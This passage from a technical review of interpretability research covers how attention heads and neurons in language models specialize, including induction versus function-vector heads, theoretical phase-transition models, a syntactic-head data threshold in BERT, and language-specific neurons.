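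No function-vector head was observed turning into an induction head. But such a change would be hard to observe, because hardly any head could have been a function-vector head before step 16,000, long after the induction heads had formed. The fact that heads were only seen changing from induction to function-vector is therefore only modest evidence that induction is a step toward becoming a function-vector head.

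Yin and Steinhardt prefer the explanation that induction is an early, simpler version of the function-vector mechanism, and that heads stop performing induction once the better mechanism develops. They concede that this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never scored high on induction. Alternatively, the changing heads may be polysemantic, and their induction scores may fall because their attention now serves several behaviours.

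They argue against the alternative by pointing out that ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously impairs learning from examples. This shows that a head can support such learning without much induction, but not that the heads that changed stopped doing induction. The induction score also misses looser matches, so a head that had shifted to matching related words, as some heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 do, would score lower while still doing something similar. Testing the same heads on both exact and looser matches at each checkpoint would help distinguish these possibilities.

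How important induction heads and function-vector heads seem depends on how in-context learning is measured. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples only about as much as ablating random heads did. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads except in the smaller models, though the difference shrank as models grew.

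These heads clearly change roles, but it is unknown whether they become more general. The function-vector score is averaged over 37 tasks, so a head that helps a little on all of them can score the same as one that helps a lot on a few. Keeping each head's score on every task at each checkpoint would give a response profile and show whether the head moves along the scale from specialist to generalist.

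### Why heads separate in stages

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain how distinct heads could arise from identical starting conditions. They share two authors and use nearly the same artificial task, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In the single-location model of Sagitova and colleagues, each sequence $X$ has $L$ tokens, which are vectors of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the model must output that token. Each head $h$ has a single trainable vector $k_h$, which it compares with every token to set its attention. The model averages the heads' outputs:

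$$\hat y(X)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}(Xk_h)^{\top}X$$

In the simplest version, the signal has two parts. One points in the same direction in every sequence, and the other lies along a second direction, with a sign that varies randomly between sequences. Any head can use the constant part. To use the random-sign part, a head has to match one sign, which makes it worse at detecting the other, so two heads do best if each matches a different sign.

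Training has two phases. First, all the heads quickly learn the constant direction, in a time that doesn't grow with $D$. Progress on the flipping direction then stalls, because its two signs cancel out on average and nothing pushes identical heads toward either sign. The heads can specialize only because their starting weights differ slightly by chance, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{D}$. These differences grow exponentially, so specialization takes a time proportional to $\log D$. In a simulation with $D=10{,}000$, the heads began learning the constant direction after about 1 unit of time and specialized after about 10.

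Heads can therefore specialize suddenly without a sudden change in the data or training procedure. When the signal has more directions, the heads learn them one after another. Sagitova and colleagues derive the second phase for a weak constant signal and small starting weights, but their simulations suggest it occurs more widely.

*Attention Head Specialization* measures how much data, rather than time, specialization requires. It trains the heads on a fixed set of $N$ sequences, with a penalty on large weights, and varies the ratio $\alpha=N/D$. Both heads are the same and use only the constant direction until $\alpha$ passes a threshold, above which they take opposite signs and the test error falls. Their alignment with the flipping direction grows continuously from zero, with a kink at the threshold that physicists call a phase transition.

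If the penalty is weak, the heads go through an intermediate phase in which they differ from each other but have not specialized. Neither head has learned the flipping direction yet, and they differ only because they have fitted chance patterns in the training data.

When the features have different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data for each weaker one. The paper also relates the data needed for the first feature to the training time needed for it. Let $C$ measure how sharply the loss curves downwards as a head starts to align with that feature. Then

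$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda}\to\frac{1}{C},\qquad \frac{\tau_c}{\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)}\to\frac{1}{C}$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the data threshold, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, $\tau_c$ the time at which specialization begins, and $\eta$ the size of the starting weights. Doubling $C$ halves both the data and the time. The result holds exactly only for a very strong penalty, very many dimensions and very small starting weights. The wider threshold calculations use a method from statistical physics whose assumptions remain unproven for this model, although simulations agree with them.

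### A data threshold in BERT

The same paper looks for a threshold in a real language model. The researchers trained a small version of BERT, with four layers of eight heads, on between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They repeated the training five times for each dataset size and evaluated the checkpoint that did best on held-out text. They measured how often the best single head's strongest attention linked a word to its grammatical parent, such as a subject to its verb.

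This score rose sharply over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes, and the loss changed abruptly in the same range. Models trained on small datasets began to overfit early, and their scores never rose sharply. This is good evidence that syntactic heads need a minimum amount of data. A finite experiment can't establish a true phase transition, though, and the threshold also depended on the learning rate.

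This result is weaker evidence that heads divide the work. The main score uses whichever single head does best across all grammatical relations, so it could rise because one head became a generalist in syntax. The researchers also scored the four most common relations separately, so that a different head could score best on each. All four appeared at about the same dataset size, whereas the theory predicts separate thresholds for features of different strengths. The relations may be about equally easy to learn.

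*Attention Head Specialization* finds the predicted sequence in a transformer trained on artificial text, where the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions. As the dataset grew, the model learned to use the most important group first and the least important last. So far, the evidence that models learn strong features before weak ones comes from artificial data.

### More heads of a smaller size

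Designers can also influence specialization through the number of heads. Kerce and Fox trained small language models on school materials and varied the number of heads while keeping the total width fixed, so that more heads meant narrower ones. They averaged each head's attention pattern over many samples to get a vector $\mathbf a_h$, then calculated how much the heads differed:

$$\text{Distinctness}=1-\frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf a_i,\mathbf a_j)$$

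Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two heads' patterns, and the sum covers each pair of heads once.

| Heads | Distinctness | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.82 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.80 |

Kerce and Fox call this quantity specialization, but it doesn't measure breadth. Two heads that each serve every task would score 1 if they always attended to different positions. Averaging the patterns over samples also removes much of what depends on content, so two heads that attend to different words could appear alike.

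The heads clearly became more distinct, but the gain in performance is uncertain. The loss fell by only 0.06, and the paper gives no error bars. In another experiment, it reports a loss of 2.48 for what appears to be the same six-head setting, a difference of 0.36, which is six times the gain from adding heads. The stated width of 512 also doesn't divide evenly into 6 or 12 heads, so some of the models must have differed slightly from the description.

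The architecture is also unusual. Its attention and MLP blocks write to separate streams, and it restricts how heads mix their outputs. Ordinary transformers might therefore respond differently to extra heads.

### Languages separate more than school subjects

Training data may affect specialization more than architecture does. Armstrong and colleagues found neurons with large, targeted effects on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in three fully trained language models. They repeated the analysis on exam questions from four subject areas: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social science, and elementary science.

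A neuron that responds equally to four conditions has 25% of its activation in each. In each model, between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons had more than 60% of their activation in one language or in code. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% in one subject area, and 99% had at most about 39%. A simple classifier could still identify the subject area from the models' activations with over 85% accuracy, so the models represent the subject without having neurons dedicated to it.

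Armstrong and colleagues conclude that dedicated neurons form only where parts of the training data use mostly different tokens. Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on Chinese mostly changes weights that English doesn't use. Training on biology questions changes largely the same weights as training on physics questions, because the questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar.

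The explanation is plausible, but "only" is too strong. Ablating the neurons that leaned most towards a subject area lowered accuracy by an average of 0.12 to 0.18 in that area and 0.03 to 0.08 in the others, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, after subtracting the effect of ablating random neurons. The subject neurons are thus slightly specialized, but a 60% cut-off hides this. Han and colleagues also found that ablating neurons for physical or social reasoning hurt performance more within the neurons' own domain than outside it, although English prompts for the two kinds of task share much of their vocabulary. Their separation was clearer, possibly because they studied larger models or because they selected neurons by attribution instead of activation.

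Armstrong and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the effect of masking the Chinese neurons on mathematics depends on how much Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw in training. Compared with masking random neurons, masking the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 10 percentage points more in Llama-3.2-3B, 1.3 points more in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and no more in Mistral-7B. But Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, probably saw more Chinese mathematics than Llama did. The 10-point difference is also only 15 of the 150 test problems.

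No one in this study trained a model on altered data, so the cause remains an inference. A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, but with every token in the biology articles replaced by a duplicate ID for one of the models. The content would stay the same, but the biology articles would no longer share tokens with the other articles. If the explanation is right, dedicated biology neurons should form only in that model.
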